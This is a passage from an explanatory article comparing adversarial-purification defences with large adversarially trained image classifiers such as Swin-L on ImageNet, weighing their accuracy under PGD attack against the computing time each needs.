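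Croce and colleagues suggest that slowness could become an advantage if it takes up more of the attacker's time than the defender's. With the numbers above, an attacker spends 1.8 hours on one image. But the defender has to purify every image, so if 1 in 10,000 is attacked, the defender spends 3 hours of processor time for each attack.

### The same computation in a larger model

An operator could instead use the extra computing time to run a larger adversarially trained model. Räber and colleagues tested 11 such models on ImageNet. One, a Swin-L transformer, scored 79.0% on clean images, within two points of an ordinary ResNet-50, and 61.9% under PGD at 4/255. A ResNet-50 took 5 milliseconds per image in the same study, and a Swin-L does about eight times as much arithmetic, so it might take around 40 milliseconds. *NADD* takes 1.08 seconds on a faster processor and scored 76.2% on clean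 images and 44.2% under attack.

Even the billion-parameter model that holds the ImageNet record, with 71.0% accuracy under attack, compares well on speed. If it divides an image into 256 patches and uses each weight once per patch, it does about 60 times as much arithmetic as a ResNet-50, which is similar to the slowdown from closed-loop control. Training it took a great deal of computation, but only has to be done once.

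When Räber and colleagues added their compression defence to the 11 robust models, every model lost accuracy, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images and 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255. They suggest that compression may remove details that robust models have learned to use.

The one-step purifier is the most likely exception. At 8/255, it scored 59.0% with a ResNet-50, while the Swin-L scored 43.0% under PGD. But the attack on the purifier was short, and a longer one might lower its score. The compression defence lost nearly half its accuracy when the attack on it grew from 10 to 400 steps. Räber and colleagues considered the purifier fast enough for a larger test, but its developers had not released the trained weights.
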